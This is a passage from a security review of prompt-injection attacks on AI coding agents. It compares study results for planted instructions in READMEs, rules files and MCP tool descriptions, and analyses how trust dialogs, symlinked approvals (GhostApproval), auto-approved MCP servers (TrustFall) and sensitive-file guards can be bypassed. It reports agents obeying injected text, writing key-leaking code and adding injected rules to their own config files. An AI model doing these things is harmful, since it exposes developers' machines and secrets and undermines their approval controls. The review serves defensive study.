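Agent programs treat rules files as authoritative, so an attacker might expect agents to follow injected instructions more often there than in a README. The 2026 studies give some support for this, but none reports how often agents followed the same instruction when it was planted in each kind of file.

Day and colleagues come closest. They tested opencode, an open-source coding agent, with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They asked the agent to explain the code in 100 public projects across ten programming languages. The planted text told it to run a script. The agent worked in a permissive mode without a user.

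When the planted text was at the start of the README, the success rate was 44.0% in the projects with the simplest structure and 26.5% in those with the most complex. The agent opened the README in about nine out of ten sessions in both groups, so most of the difference came from how often it then followed the instructions. The researchers suggest that a model is more likely to treat the planted text as part of the code in projects with many separate parts.

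The researchers tested attacks in source-file comments on a smaller set of ten projects. The attacks worked in 38% of sessions when the file was two folder levels down, 24% at three levels and 8.5% at four. The rate fell mostly because the agent opened deeper files less often. A README attack worked in 25.7% of sessions on the same projects, so a comment in a prominent source file can be more effective than a README.

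Day and colleagues report a higher success rate for rules files than for the other two entry points, but the text of their paper doesn't give the figure. Another of their tests indirectly supports this result. When they left the attack in the README and added a rules file telling the agent not to run scripts from the repository, the success rate fell from 25.7% to 10.2%. A rule can therefore change what the model does with text elsewhere in the project, and an attacker who controls the rules file would have the same influence.

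The README results also vary a lot within the study. In a separate test of position, the model obeyed plain text near the top of the file in 8% of the sessions in which the agent opened it, and plain text near the end in 2%. Near the end, compliance rose to 20% when the text imitated the markers that separate system and user messages, which fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues describe. All these rates are well below the 31% to 48% in the main test. This may be partly because the main test put the text on the first line of the README, while the position test counted anywhere in the first 15% as near the top.

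#### Automatically loaded files and referenced files

An automatically loaded rules file can tell the agent to read other notes, such as a list of preferred software. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, tested attacks through both kinds of file. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Each model had ten trials for each of three attacks:

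- **In the automatically loaded file**, a rule required every new Python file to include code that read the user's private login key and printed it.
- **In a referenced file of software preferences**, a note told the agent to install an old version of a package with known security flaws.
- **In a referenced file of general behaviour**, a rule told the agent to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money.

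Averaged over the four models, the attack in the automatically loaded file worked in 27.5% of trials. The attacks in referenced files worked more often, with the package attack succeeding in 67.5% of trials and the credit card attack in 37.5%. Gadgil and colleagues warn against comparing these rates, because the difference may come from what the attacks asked the agent to do rather than from the files. Installing a package is a normal part of setting up a project, unlike printing a private key. The results still show that an attacker can succeed without editing the rules file itself, as long as that file points the agent to the poisoned one.

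#### Different results for Codex and Claude Code

In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied skills, compared persistent attacks with ordinary ones. They ran Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with default settings in an isolated container. In the persistent cases, the harmful instruction was already in AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md when the session began. In the ordinary cases, it was in an email, web page or other file that the agent read during the task. They counted an attack as successful if the state of the computer or a simulated application showed the harm afterwards, for instance if a file was missing.

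Against Codex, 19 of 30 persistent attacks succeeded (63.3%), compared with 7 of 30 ordinary ones (23.3%). Against Claude Code, 4 of 30 persistent attacks (13.3%) and 5 of 30 ordinary ones (16.7%) succeeded. Using the rules file made attacks much more effective against Codex but made no clear difference against Claude Code.

The two sets of cases used different tasks and attacks, so the location of the text may not explain the whole gap for Codex. Claude Code also completed the user's own task in only 36.7% of cases in both sets, while Codex completed it in at least 70%. An agent that abandons a task can't be misled later in it, so Claude Code may have avoided some attacks only because it stopped working early.

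Text in a rules file always reaches the model. Models may also obey it more readily, but the evidence for this is reasonably good only for Codex and is weak for Claude Code.

### How often can outside text change the rules?

Li and colleagues also measured how often an attacker could get an agent to edit its own rules file. The agents started with a clean file and read outside material designed to make them add a harmful standing instruction. Codex added it in 76.7% of 30 cases and Claude Code in 43.3%. The agents installed a malicious skill less often, in 53.3% of cases for Codex and 10.0% for Claude Code, because they had to find a whole package and put it in the right folder.

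Gadgil and colleagues had much less success. Early in the project, they found it difficult to make agents overwrite their own trusted files, so they planted the text themselves for the main experiments. The difficulty is surprising because one of the files in the workspace told the agent to save anything useful without asking the user.

The way Li and colleagues chose their cases probably explains part of this. They used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write the attacks, then tried each one on OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent running the same model. They kept only the attacks that worked. After 1,500 attempts, about 20% of the attacks meant to poison a file had worked, and 46% of those that started from a poisoned file.

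The rates for Codex and Claude Code therefore measure how often an attack that has already fooled one agent also fools another. This is a realistic test because attackers can try out their text before using it, but the rates would probably be lower for attacks not selected this way.

An attacker who starts with a web page needs both stages to succeed. If the stages were independent, the full attack would work about 49% of the time against Codex (0.767 × 0.633) and 6% against Claude Code (0.433 × 0.133). These are rough estimates because the researchers tested the stages separately and with different attacks.

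### What happens in later sessions

Gadgil and colleagues also repeated each attack after an unrelated session in the same workspace. With Haiku 4.5, the rate for the private key attack rose from 60% to 100%. The first session had left the harmful code in the project, and the researchers think the model was less likely to treat this code as suspicious when it found it in an existing file.

Haiku's rate for the package attack fell from 80% to 10% in the second session because the old package was already installed, so a lower rate in that session doesn't necessarily mean that the model had become more careful.

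An agent can refuse an injected instruction without removing it. Opus 4.7 refused to write the code that exposed the key, but the rule was still in the file at the end of every trial. For the credit card rule, it typically warned the user and asked whether to delete the rule. GPT-5.2 always removed the private key rule and often wrote a new rule against exposing secrets. In the package attack, it didn't install the package, but it copied the instruction from the notes into AGENTS.md, where every later session would load it.

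Asking before deleting a rule is reasonable, since the user may have written it. But if the user ignores the warning and later switches to a cheaper model, that model will receive the same instruction.

Even a low success rate can be serious if the injected text stays in place. If an attack works in a share *p* of sessions and the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a 5% rate, a team that runs 20 sessions has a 64% chance of at least one successful attack. Real sessions are not fully independent, as Haiku's results show, so the formula gives only a rough estimate.

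### Comparing the results

One study in the table, *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026), has no success rates. The researchers connected seven AI tools to a malicious MCP server in November 2025. They tried four attacks hidden in tool descriptions and graded each result as safe, partial or unsafe.

| Study | Agent and model | Where the planted text was | Number of runs | What counted as success | Result |
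|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Cursor, Auto mode | Rules file | 314 on each of five projects | The agent ran at least part of the target command | 66.9% to 84.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Cursor with Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rules file | 314 per model | Same | Claude 69.1%; Gemini 73.9% or 76.8% (the paper gives both) |
| Liu and colleagues | Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rules file | 314 per model | Same | Claude 52.2%; Gemini 41.1% |
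| Day and colleagues | opencode with gpt-oss-120b | Start of README | 1,261 on 100 projects | The planted script ran | 26.5% to 44.0%, by project structure |
| Day and colleagues | opencode with gpt-oss-120b | Source file, two to four levels down | Ten projects | Same | 38%, 24% and 8.5% |
| Gadgil and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex | Automatically loaded file | 10 per model | The agent wrote code to expose a private key | Haiku 4.5 80%; Opus 4.7 0%; GPT-5.2 30%; GPT-5.5 0% |
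| Gadgil and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex | Referenced preferences | 10 per model | The agent installed the old package | Haiku 4.5 100%; Opus 4.7 90%; GPT-5.2 0%; GPT-5.5 80% |
| Gadgil and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex | Referenced behaviour file | 10 per model | The agent recommended the credit card | Haiku 4.5 10%; Opus 4.7 0%; GPT-5.2 40%; GPT-5.5 100% |
| Li and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.4 | AGENTS.md, or outside material | 30 each | The harm was visible afterwards | AGENTS.md 63.3%; outside material 23.3% |
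| Li and colleagues | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | CLAUDE.md, or outside material | 30 each | Same | CLAUDE.md 13.3%; outside material 16.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | Seven tools, including Cursor and Claude Code | Descriptions of MCP tools | Four attacks | The researchers graded the outcome | No rate; Cursor was unsafe in all four |

The safest comparisons are within a single study where only one thing changes. Cursor and Copilot were tested with the same 314 payloads on the same project, so the gap between them with Claude Sonnet 4 is informative. The difference between models in one row of *Bad Memory* is also informative, though each rate comes from only ten trials. Haiku's rate for the private key attack, for example, was 80% in one set of trials and 60% in another with the same set-up.

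The 84% for Cursor in 2025 and the 63.3% for Codex in 2026 are not evidence that agents have become safer, because the agents, models, payloads and tasks all changed. The 2025 test also counted partly completed commands, and the 2026 test left out attacks that had failed against another agent.

The choice of test can matter more than the choice of model. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed no more than 1% of the attacks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two existing sets of agent tests. In OpenClaw, more than 60% of the new attacks on the same models poisoned a persistent file.

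### Are newer models safer?

Newer and larger models resist some attacks much better. Across all their experiments, Gadgil and colleagues tried in 70 sessions to get Opus 4.7 to write code that would expose a private key, and it never did. Ten failed attempts would have been compatible with a true success rate of more than a quarter, but 70 suggest that the rate is below about 5% for this wording of the attack.

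The same model installed the vulnerable package in nine out of ten trials. In the tenth, it identified known flaws in the old version and refused. GPT-5.5 also rejected the private key attack every time, but it recommended the credit card in all ten trials, compared with four for the older GPT-5.2. The stronger models identify plainly harmful instructions, but they have less evidence that an instruction was injected when it could be the user's real preference.

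The order of the attacks also changed the results. When the private key attack came first, neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 installed the vulnerable package. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the obvious attack made the models more suspicious of other text in the workspace. An attacker may therefore do better with a single believable instruction than with several.

How often attacks succeed depends on the agent program as well as the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.0% of the attacks on persistent files worked in OpenClaw, but only 6.0% worked in SeClaw, an agent designed for security. SeClaw also completed fewer of the users' tasks, 50.0% compared with 76.0% for OpenClaw. An attack success rate for a model is therefore of little use without the name of the program that ran it.

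None of these studies tests GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which were all released in September 2026. The newest models tested in a coding agent are Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Their results may not hold for later models, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 differ so much.

### When does an attempted action become a completed one?

The private key attack counts as successful once the agent writes harmful code. The key leaks only if someone runs that code and the attacker can see the output, and Gadgil and colleagues did not steal any real keys. By contrast, Day and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the script runs. An 80% rate in the first study and a 38% rate in the second therefore represent different amounts of damage.

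In *Your AI, My Shell*, most failed attacks failed early. On the project where the researchers compared models, the agent ran no commands or only ordinary ones in nearly all the failed runs. In fewer than 3% of runs, it started the attack but didn't get far enough to count as a success. Agents could adjust their approach during an attack. When a payload asked for cloud credentials, Cursor first searched the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the folders where users keep their files.

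The permissive mode in the opencode study had a similar effect to auto-approval in *Your AI, My Shell*. *Bad Memory* does not specify approval settings when describing its method. None of the four studies had developers decide whether to allow the harmful actions.

A developer who sees an approval prompt may still allow the action. In the test by Huang and colleagues, Cursor read sensitive files only after the user approved it, but the prompt did not warn of the risk. The researchers graded the result as unsafe.

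Some attacks can also avoid the approval prompt. Liu and colleagues changed their payloads so that the agent would put the harmful commands in the project's source code. In 277 of 314 tests on one project (88.2%), the resulting file contained them. The researchers argue that this attack doesn't need auto-approval, because developers will eventually run their own programs. They did not test whether developers would notice the commands first. Turning off the agent's command-line access would not have kept the harmful code out of the project.

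### Attackers who adapt

An attacker whose text fails can rewrite it and try again, but none of the four studies tested this against the agents it measured. Liu and colleagues used direct language and did not try to hide the payloads from a reader. Gadgil and colleagues used a single wording for each attack. Li and colleagues selected attacks that had worked against OpenClaw, rather than against Codex or Claude Code.

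Other research suggests that attackers succeed much more often when they adapt to a defence. Gadgil and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks, with success rates above 90%, by tailoring their methods to each defence. Day and colleagues' protective rules file cut the success rate of attacks with fixed wording by about 60%, but they don't think it would work against an attacker who rewrote the text to get around it.

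## Do trust prompts and approval dialogs protect the developer?

None of the studies that measured attack success rates tested what developers do when an editor asks for permission. Vendors have cited both trust and approval prompts when declining vulnerability reports, so it matters what the developer can learn from each prompt and what she agrees to by accepting it.

### What restricted mode turns off

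VS Code has had workspace trust since 2021. According to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* (2021), the editor asks about a project's authors rather than its code because it can't tell whether code is malicious or where it came from, but the developer may know who wrote it. Until she trusts a folder, she can still read and edit its files in restricted mode. The table lists what this mode disables or limits, according to Microsoft's current *Workspace Trust* documentation.

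| Feature | In restricted mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | They don't run | An agent could read any file in the project, including one with planted instructions |
| Terminal | It stays closed by default | A command-line shell can run code from the folder when it starts |
| Tasks | The developer can't run or even list them | Task definitions come with the repository |
| Debugging | She can't start a session | Debugging starts other programs |
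| Project settings | VS Code ignores the riskier ones | Some settings name a program to run |
| Extensions | Most are off or limited unless they declare support for the mode | Extensions run code, and project settings can misdirect them |

The restricted settings include the PHP program's location, which IDEsaster's program-path attack changed. But restricted mode can't stop a malicious extension that the developer has already installed, because the extension can ignore the restrictions.

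Until June 2026, VS Code showed a trust dialog as soon as the developer opened a new folder, before she could look at any files. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.126* (2026) changed the default so that new folders open in restricted mode with a banner, and she can trust them later. Earlier that year, Daniel Imms of the VS Code team had doubted that this would ever happen. Visual Studio Magazine reports that he thought opening everything in restricted mode would add to users' confusion.

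The new default helps a developer who only wants to read unfamiliar code. If she wants to use the agent, the delay protects her only if she inspects the project before trusting it.

### What the developer agrees to when she trusts a folder

Trusting a folder lifts all these restrictions at once. The project's settings take effect, tasks and debugging become available, and agents can run. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that the project's MCP servers can then start without a separate prompt. VS Code may show a separate prompt for servers from other sources, and another if their configuration changes.

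Microsoft therefore advises developers to check tasks, hooks and server commands before they trust a project. These are the right things to check, but they are in several files with different formats, and the developer has to understand them without the agent's help.

Trusting a folder also trusts its subfolders. Microsoft suggests keeping trusted repositories in one parent folder and unfamiliar ones in another, and Imms organises his own projects this way. This saves repeated decisions, but if a developer clones a stranger's project into the trusted folder by mistake, it opens with full trust and without a prompt. Version 1.126 removed a button for trusting the parent folder because users could easily confuse it with the button for trusting only the project.

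VS Code keeps a list of trusted folders by location, so a project stays trusted when its contents change. An update might add a malicious hook long after the developer chose to trust the folder. Being right about a project's maintainers may not protect her either. Microsoft's documentation describes repositories from well-known organisations as usually safe to trust and gives Microsoft's own repositories as an example. Yet after the June 2026 attack on Azure/durabletask, GitHub disabled 73 affected Microsoft repositories, according to The Hacker News.

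### Trusted folders in command-line agents

Command-line agents show a similar trust prompt when they start. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot CLI, the command-line version of Copilot, lets the developer trust the current folder and everything below it for one session or permanently. By default, the agent can access only that folder, its subfolders and the system's temporary folder.

When the developer starts an interactive session in a folder she hasn't trusted, Claude Code asks whether she trusts it. Anthropic explains that if she starts the session in her home folder, Claude Code keeps her answer only for that session. If Claude Code saved the answer permanently, she could trust almost every project on her machine with one key press.

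In Gemini CLI, unlike in VS Code, the agent can still work in an untrusted folder, but with fewer features. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, Gemini CLI ignores the project's environment files and doesn't connect to MCP servers or load custom commands. It also asks before every tool call, even if the user normally allows auto-approval.

VS Code keeps the agent away from planted text until the developer decides to trust the project. Gemini CLI lets the developer ask the agent about an unfamiliar project, but then the developer depends on approval prompts to stop any harmful action that the project's text leads the agent to attempt. Zed has also added a restricted mode, in which it doesn't apply a new project's settings or start the MCP servers they define.

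All of these protections depend on the program waiting for an answer before it acts on the project's configuration. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33068* reports that versions of Claude Code earlier than 2.1.53 read the permission mode set by the repository before deciding whether to show the trust dialog. A malicious repository could set the mode that bypasses approvals, and the dialog would never appear. In a similar flaw, CVE-2025-59536, a project's server started before the developer could answer.

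### TrustFall: four tools, four dialogs

In May 2026, Adversa AI compared the trust dialogs of four command-line agents. All four start the project's MCP servers once the developer accepts the dialog. Accepting is the default in each, so the developer only has to press Enter.

| Tool | Does the dialog mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
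| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Adversa AI considers Gemini CLI's dialog the most informative because it shows which servers will start. However, the attacker chooses the servers' names. In the researchers' example, the malicious server is called "linter", the usual word for a tool that checks code for mistakes. A developer would need to see the command too, and even then she might not recognise a harmful one.

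Claude Code's dialog was more specific before version 2.1. It warned that the project's server file could lead to code execution, and it let the developer trust the folder with MCP servers turned off. The newer dialog asks whether she created the project or trusts it, and says Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". Adversa AI objects to the word "here", since an MCP server runs with all the developer's privileges and can read her login keys or other projects.

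The researchers also compare two settings that a repository can contain. If the repository tries to turn off approval prompts, Claude Code shows a second warning in red, with refusal as the default. If it approves its own MCP servers, Claude Code shows no second warning. Adversa AI considers the second setting more dangerous because the server's program starts immediately, whereas turning off approval prompts does no harm until the model requests a harmful action. Anthropic replied that the settings affect different parts of the product, and that the extra warning for one doesn't mean the other needs one.

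That reply explains why two engineering teams might have handled the settings differently, but a developer who sees the dialog still gets a strong warning about one kind of unapproved execution and none about another.

According to Anthropic's documentation, servers defined in a project's own file have a separate approval prompt. In the TrustFall attack, the repository's settings approved the server in advance, so that prompt didn't appear. The documentation may describe the ordinary case, or Anthropic may have changed the behaviour since Adversa AI tested version 2.1.129.

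Adversa AI proposes that Claude Code ignore such approvals in any project file. It also wants a separate dialog for MCP servers that defaults to refusal and requires a decision for each new server. Teams could still share servers, but each developer would have to approve them on their own machine.

There is less evidence on the other vendors. Adversa AI tested their tools only after Anthropic had declined its report, and chose not to report the behaviour to each company because it saw a shared convention rather than separate bugs. Its account therefore includes no response from Google, Cursor or GitHub. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, says in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that agent mode in VS Code behaves the same way, with different approval messages.

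### Automated runs with nobody to ask

Claude Code shows no trust prompt on a build server, and the official GitHub Action for running it turns on a project's MCP servers automatically. An attacker therefore needs only one file in a proposed change, the one that defines the server. In Adversa AI's test, the server sent the build machine's environment variables to the researchers within seconds of the run starting, including a secret they had planted for the test.

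Gemini CLI also used to trust every folder in automated runs. According to Mondoo's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, Google treated this as a vulnerability and now requires explicit trust before Gemini CLI loads a project's configuration in such a run. Existing build processes therefore stop loading project settings until someone updates the processes.

Google's solution leaves the decision to whoever sets up the build process. That person can judge which branches are safe, but can't examine every future change in advance. Adversa AI recommends running Claude Code only on code that someone has already reviewed, and keeping production passwords and keys off machines that run Claude Code on strangers' changes.

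### Approving one action at a time

After the developer has trusted a project, approval prompts let her control what the agent does in it. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes three permission levels for Copilot sessions in VS Code. With manual permissions, the default, VS Code prompts her about actions that her settings don't already allow. With assisted permissions, a language model assesses each tool call first. With "Allow all", everything runs without a prompt.

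Even with manual permissions, VS Code runs many read-only commands automatically and asks before riskier ones, such as deleting a file. It tells the two apart by analysing the text of the command. Microsoft warns that this analysis can miss part of a command or fail to recognise a disguised one, and describes automatic approval of commands as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

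A single approval can also cover more than the action shown on screen. If Copilot CLI asks to delete one file and the developer approves the tool for the rest of the session, the agent can then delete any other file without asking again, according to GitHub's documentation. In VS Code, the developer can approve a command's opening words, so that later commands with the same beginning run automatically. Approving a build command this way is riskier than it looks, because the project's files determine what the command does and the agent may be able to edit them.

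### GhostApproval: consent to the wrong file

Wiz tested whether an approval prompt identifies the file that the agent will actually change. Its researchers disguised a symbolic link as a settings file and tried more than one target for it. In one version, the link led to the list of keys that can log in to the developer's machine, and the README told the agent to add a line containing the attacker's key. If the machine accepted remote logins, the attacker could then get in without a password. In another, the link led to a file that the shell runs whenever the developer opens a terminal.

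All six assistants followed the link, but they differed in what the developer saw and when.

| Product | What the developer saw | When the file changed | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button | Before the button appeared | Fixed on 27 May (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons | Before the buttons appeared | Acknowledged the report; no fix |
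| Augment | No prompt or buttons | Without consent | Acknowledged the report; no fix |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | After she accepted | Declined; current versions show a warning |
| Cursor | The proposed edit, under the link's name | After she accepted | Fixed in version 3.0 on 5 June (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's name | After she accepted | Fixed on 22 May |

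In Amazon Q and Windsurf, the developer could only undo a change after the agent made it. An Undo button is useful for a bad edit to source code, but if the change gives an attacker access, the attacker might log in before she presses it. Augment gave her no chance to object. It also followed links when reading files, and in one test it displayed in the chat a cloud access key from outside the project.

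The Claude Code result is surprising because the model's reasoning had identified the real file behind the link, yet the approval prompt showed the developer only the harmless name. The agent program built the prompt from the path in the model's request and did not include what the reasoning had identified.

Anthropic and Wiz also disagree about when Claude Code began to warn users. Anthropic says a warning about symbolic links shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz reported the problem. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as vulnerable. The first warning may not have covered the case Wiz tested. Wiz confirms that versions from 2.1.173 onwards find the link's real target and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file.

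Other researchers found the same weakness independently. In May 2026, Adversa AI published SymJack, an attack in which the developer approves what looks like an ordinary file copy, but a symbolic link redirects the copy into the agent's settings. Cursor's advisory credits Cato AI Labs as well as Wiz, according to The Hacker News, which found no sign that anyone had used GhostApproval in a real attack.

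### How to repair the dialog

Wiz recommends finding the real path before showing the prompt, warning about files outside the workspace, and writing nothing until the developer agrees. A safe edit would go like this:

1. The model requests an edit to a file.
2. The agent program asks the operating system to follow any links and return the file's real location.
3. It checks whether that location is inside the workspace.
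4. It shows the developer the real path and the proposed change, with a prominent warning if the file is outside.
5. If she agrees, it writes to the location it showed her.

The last step matters because another program could change the link while the developer reads the prompt. If the agent program followed the original link again after she agreed, it could still write to the wrong file.

The agent program can fix this by using the operating system to find where a link leads, so the model doesn't have to notice anything suspicious. But the check has to cover every way of writing a file. GitHub warns that when Copilot CLI checks the paths in shell commands, it resolves links for existing files but not for files that a command is about to create. An attacker might exploit this with a link to a place where no file exists yet.

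Dialogs can also hide part of an action. Adversa AI describes another attack, DeepJack, on the dialog that Cursor shows before it installs an MCP server. The dialog contained the server's whole command, but the command was so long that the harmful part scrolled out of view, and a developer could approve it without seeing what it would do.

### When the dialog is accurate but the action is harmful

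Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes an attack that better path checks would not prevent. In 2025, the security company put a file in a project and named the file with an instruction for AI assistants to read it. The file contained a second instruction, to run the project's setup script. VS Code included the project's file names in the prompt, so the first instruction reached the model whenever the developer sent Copilot a message, even just a greeting. The script then sent the contents of a file on the developer's machine to an outside server.

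The attack didn't work every time, and some of the actions needed approval. But the developer might approve actions quickly, and many projects have a setup script that she would expect the agent to run. She could see the exact command in the dialog and still have no reason to refuse, because the harmful part was inside the script.

Tenable also tried versions of the attack without a script, in which the agent sent the data out itself, for instance through VS Code's built-in browser. It found that planting fewer files makes the project look less suspicious, but the developer then has to approve more actions.

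Microsoft decided in October 2025 that the behaviour was not a vulnerability, because workspace trust already covers the risk of malicious files in a project. For a stranger's repository, this is consistent with Microsoft's documentation, which warns that any file could carry an injection. The argument is weaker for a project the developer has good reason to trust, since one malicious dependency can add a file name that reaches the model, as *Takedown* showed.

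### Who is responsible after the developer agrees?

Anthropic and Microsoft treat a developer's decision to trust a project as acceptance of its risks, as they did when they declined Forever's reports about built-in browsers.

Imms made the fullest defence of this position when attackers were using VS Code tasks to run malware. He argued that a code editor has to run a project's code to compile it, test it or offer good suggestions. Many features and extensions had begun to show their own security warnings before workspace trust replaced them with a single prompt. The team considered adding more detail to the prompt but decided it would be too much. VS Code also can't show the developer exactly what will run, because that depends on the extensions she has installed. He thought that, at some point, the developer is responsible if she dismisses a large warning and trusts something she doesn't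 really trust.

Others in the discussion replied that the warning read like boilerplate. One had used VS Code for years without knowing exactly what restricted mode was. Imms acknowledged that people often open a folder just to read a log or make a quick edit, and passed the point on to the colleague responsible for the feature.

Researchers have two replies to the vendors, and they support different changes. The first is that the developer has no real choice. Gal Weizman of Forever told Help Net Security that an AI tool is unusable in an untrusted project, so everyone accepts the prompt, which therefore "provides zero protection to the user". That is a fair description of VS Code for anyone who wants to use the agent, but it is too strong for a developer who only wants to read the code, because restricted mode protects her. Gemini CLI offers something in between, an agent that runs with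 restrictions, although Google's documentation doesn't show whether developers find it useful.

The other reply is that consent requires accurate information. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may decide where its security boundary lies. But it argues that a reasonable person who trusts a folder thinks she is trusting the code in it, and doesn't expect to start a program that can read everything else on her machine. Wiz makes the same argument about GhostApproval, but says it doesn't have a definitive answer about who is responsible.

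The vendors' case is stronger for TrustFall than for GhostApproval. Claude Code's trust dialog at least warns that Claude Code will be able to execute files, though it leaves out the servers and understates their reach. In GhostApproval, the developer approved an edit to one file and the agent changed another, so her approval didn't cover the actual change. Anthropic would then have to rely on her decision to trust the folder. But approval prompts exist because trusting a folder doesn't mean agreeing to everything an agent might do there, and a prompt that names the wrong file can't get her consent to the real edit, whoever is to blame for the malicious repository.

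AWS, Google and Cursor accepted this in practice and fixed the problem within about 14 weeks of Wiz's reports. Their fixes show that vendors could give developers better information while keeping their trust model, but who is responsible when a developer trusts a malicious project remains unsettled.

### Do developers stop reading the prompts?

Approval fatigue means paying less attention to prompts after seeing many of them. VS Code's documentation lists it as a practical limitation of approvals, especially in long sessions. Adversa AI claims that developers click through trust prompts dozens of times a week.

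Developers are likely to approve prompts without reading them when nearly all the prompts are harmless. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a developer who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time, and each harmless prompt gives her another reason not to read the next one. The harmful prompt may also look just like the others, as it did in Tenable's attack.

However, this is an argument, and Microsoft, Tenable and Adversa AI don't report any experiment that measured how often developers approved a harmful action, or whether they did so more often late in a session. The complaints about VS Code's warning came from people who chose to join an online discussion, so they can't show how common the problem is. GhostApproval isn't evidence of fatigue either, since even a developer who read every word of the prompt would have seen the wrong file name.

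Vendors have nevertheless tried to address the problem, mostly by making their products ask for approval less often. VS Code lets developers save approvals, though each saved approval also removes a chance to notice an attack. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced sandboxing for Claude Code, partly so that the agent could work within fixed limits with fewer prompts.

### Can a model decide which actions need approval?

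Assisted permissions are another attempt to reduce the number of prompts. A language model approves the tool calls it classifies as safe, and the developer sees only the rest. Copilot CLI has a similar option. Codex goes further with its Auto-Review preset, which sends approval requests to an automatic reviewer instead of the developer.

A judge could make the developer safer by leaving her with few enough prompts to read properly, but it could also approve an attack that she would have noticed. Let *h* be the share of harmful actions that she would reject if she saw every prompt. Let *j* be the share that the judge passes on to her, and *k* the share of those that she then rejects. With manual permissions she stops *h* of the attacks, and with a judge she stops *j* × *k*, so the judge helps only if

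*j* × *k* > *h*

Suppose a tired developer rejects 30% of harmful actions without the judge. If the judge sends her 90% of them and she rejects 60% of those because she now has time to read them, she stops 54% overall. A more careful developer who already rejects 70% might reject 75% of the harmful actions she sees when there are fewer prompts, but she would then stop only 67.5% overall. These numbers are invented, and Microsoft and GitHub don't give real ones in their documentation for these features. Microsoft warns that the judge can make mistakes and doesn't replace the developer's own judgement.

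With Auto-Review, the developer's own attention no longer matters for those requests, and the share of attacks stopped depends on the reviewer alone.

The closest evidence on how a judge might fail comes from agent A3 in *Takedown*, where planted text influenced the model's own decision about whether a command needed approval. A separate judge should be harder to mislead, especially if it never sees the planted text. But a judge that sees only the requested action has the same problem as the developer in GhostApproval, because an edit to a file with a harmless name looks safe even when the file is a link. Giving the judge the whole conversation could help it detect the link, but would also expose it to the attacker's instructions. The agent program can avoid part of this dilemma by finding the real path itself and giving it to the judge with the request.

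## What do locked settings files and sandboxes protect, and what do they miss?

An agent can save most edits automatically but require the developer's approval for changes to the files where an edit could do the most harm. Microsoft added this kind of guard to VS Code in September 2025, a month after fixing the flaw that let Copilot turn off its own approval prompts.

### How an editor guards sensitive files

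The guard is a list of path patterns. Each pattern sets whether edits to matching files are approved automatically or need confirmation. When the model requests an edit, the agent program checks the file's path against the list before saving anything. If the edit needs confirmation, the program waits for the developer to accept or reject it.

Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* gives an example that approves edits to every file except JSON files in a .vscode folder, where VS Code keeps a project's settings, and files named .env, which often hold passwords and keys. The table applies these rules to several files that an attacker might want to change.

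| File | What it does | Result under the example |
|---|---|---|
| .vscode/settings.json | Holds the project's settings | The program asks first |
| .vscode/tasks.json in a subfolder | Defines tasks | The program asks first, because the pattern covers every .vscode folder |
| .env | Holds secrets | The program asks first |
| .env.local | Often holds secrets for one machine | The program saves the edit, because the name is different |
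| team.code-workspace | Lists the folders in a workspace and holds settings for them | The program saves the edit |
| AGENTS.md | Gives agents standing instructions | The program saves the edit |

VS Code's default list is broader than this, but it also protects a file only if one of its patterns matches.

### VS Code's guard and its first repairs

Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) introduced the guard on 11 September. By default, VS Code would ask the user before an agent edited common system folders, dotfiles or files outside the workspace. A rule for dotfiles would not match a multi-folder workspace file, because its name doesn't have to start with a dot. This may be why Microsoft had to fix that case separately in November.

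The same release made it harder to turn on auto-approval for every tool. Microsoft had found that users enabled this setting without thinking through the consequences, and that some wrongly believed they needed it to auto-approve commands. Microsoft renamed the setting and did not carry over users' earlier choices, so people who wanted it had to turn it on again and accept a warning.

On 11 November, Microsoft's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025) and a second Microsoft advisory with the same title each disclosed a different gap in the new guard. Both gaps affected Copilot Chat 0.32.4 and earlier. Through either gap, planted text could lead the agent to edit a sensitive file, such as the project's settings, without the usual confirmation, which could let an attacker run code.

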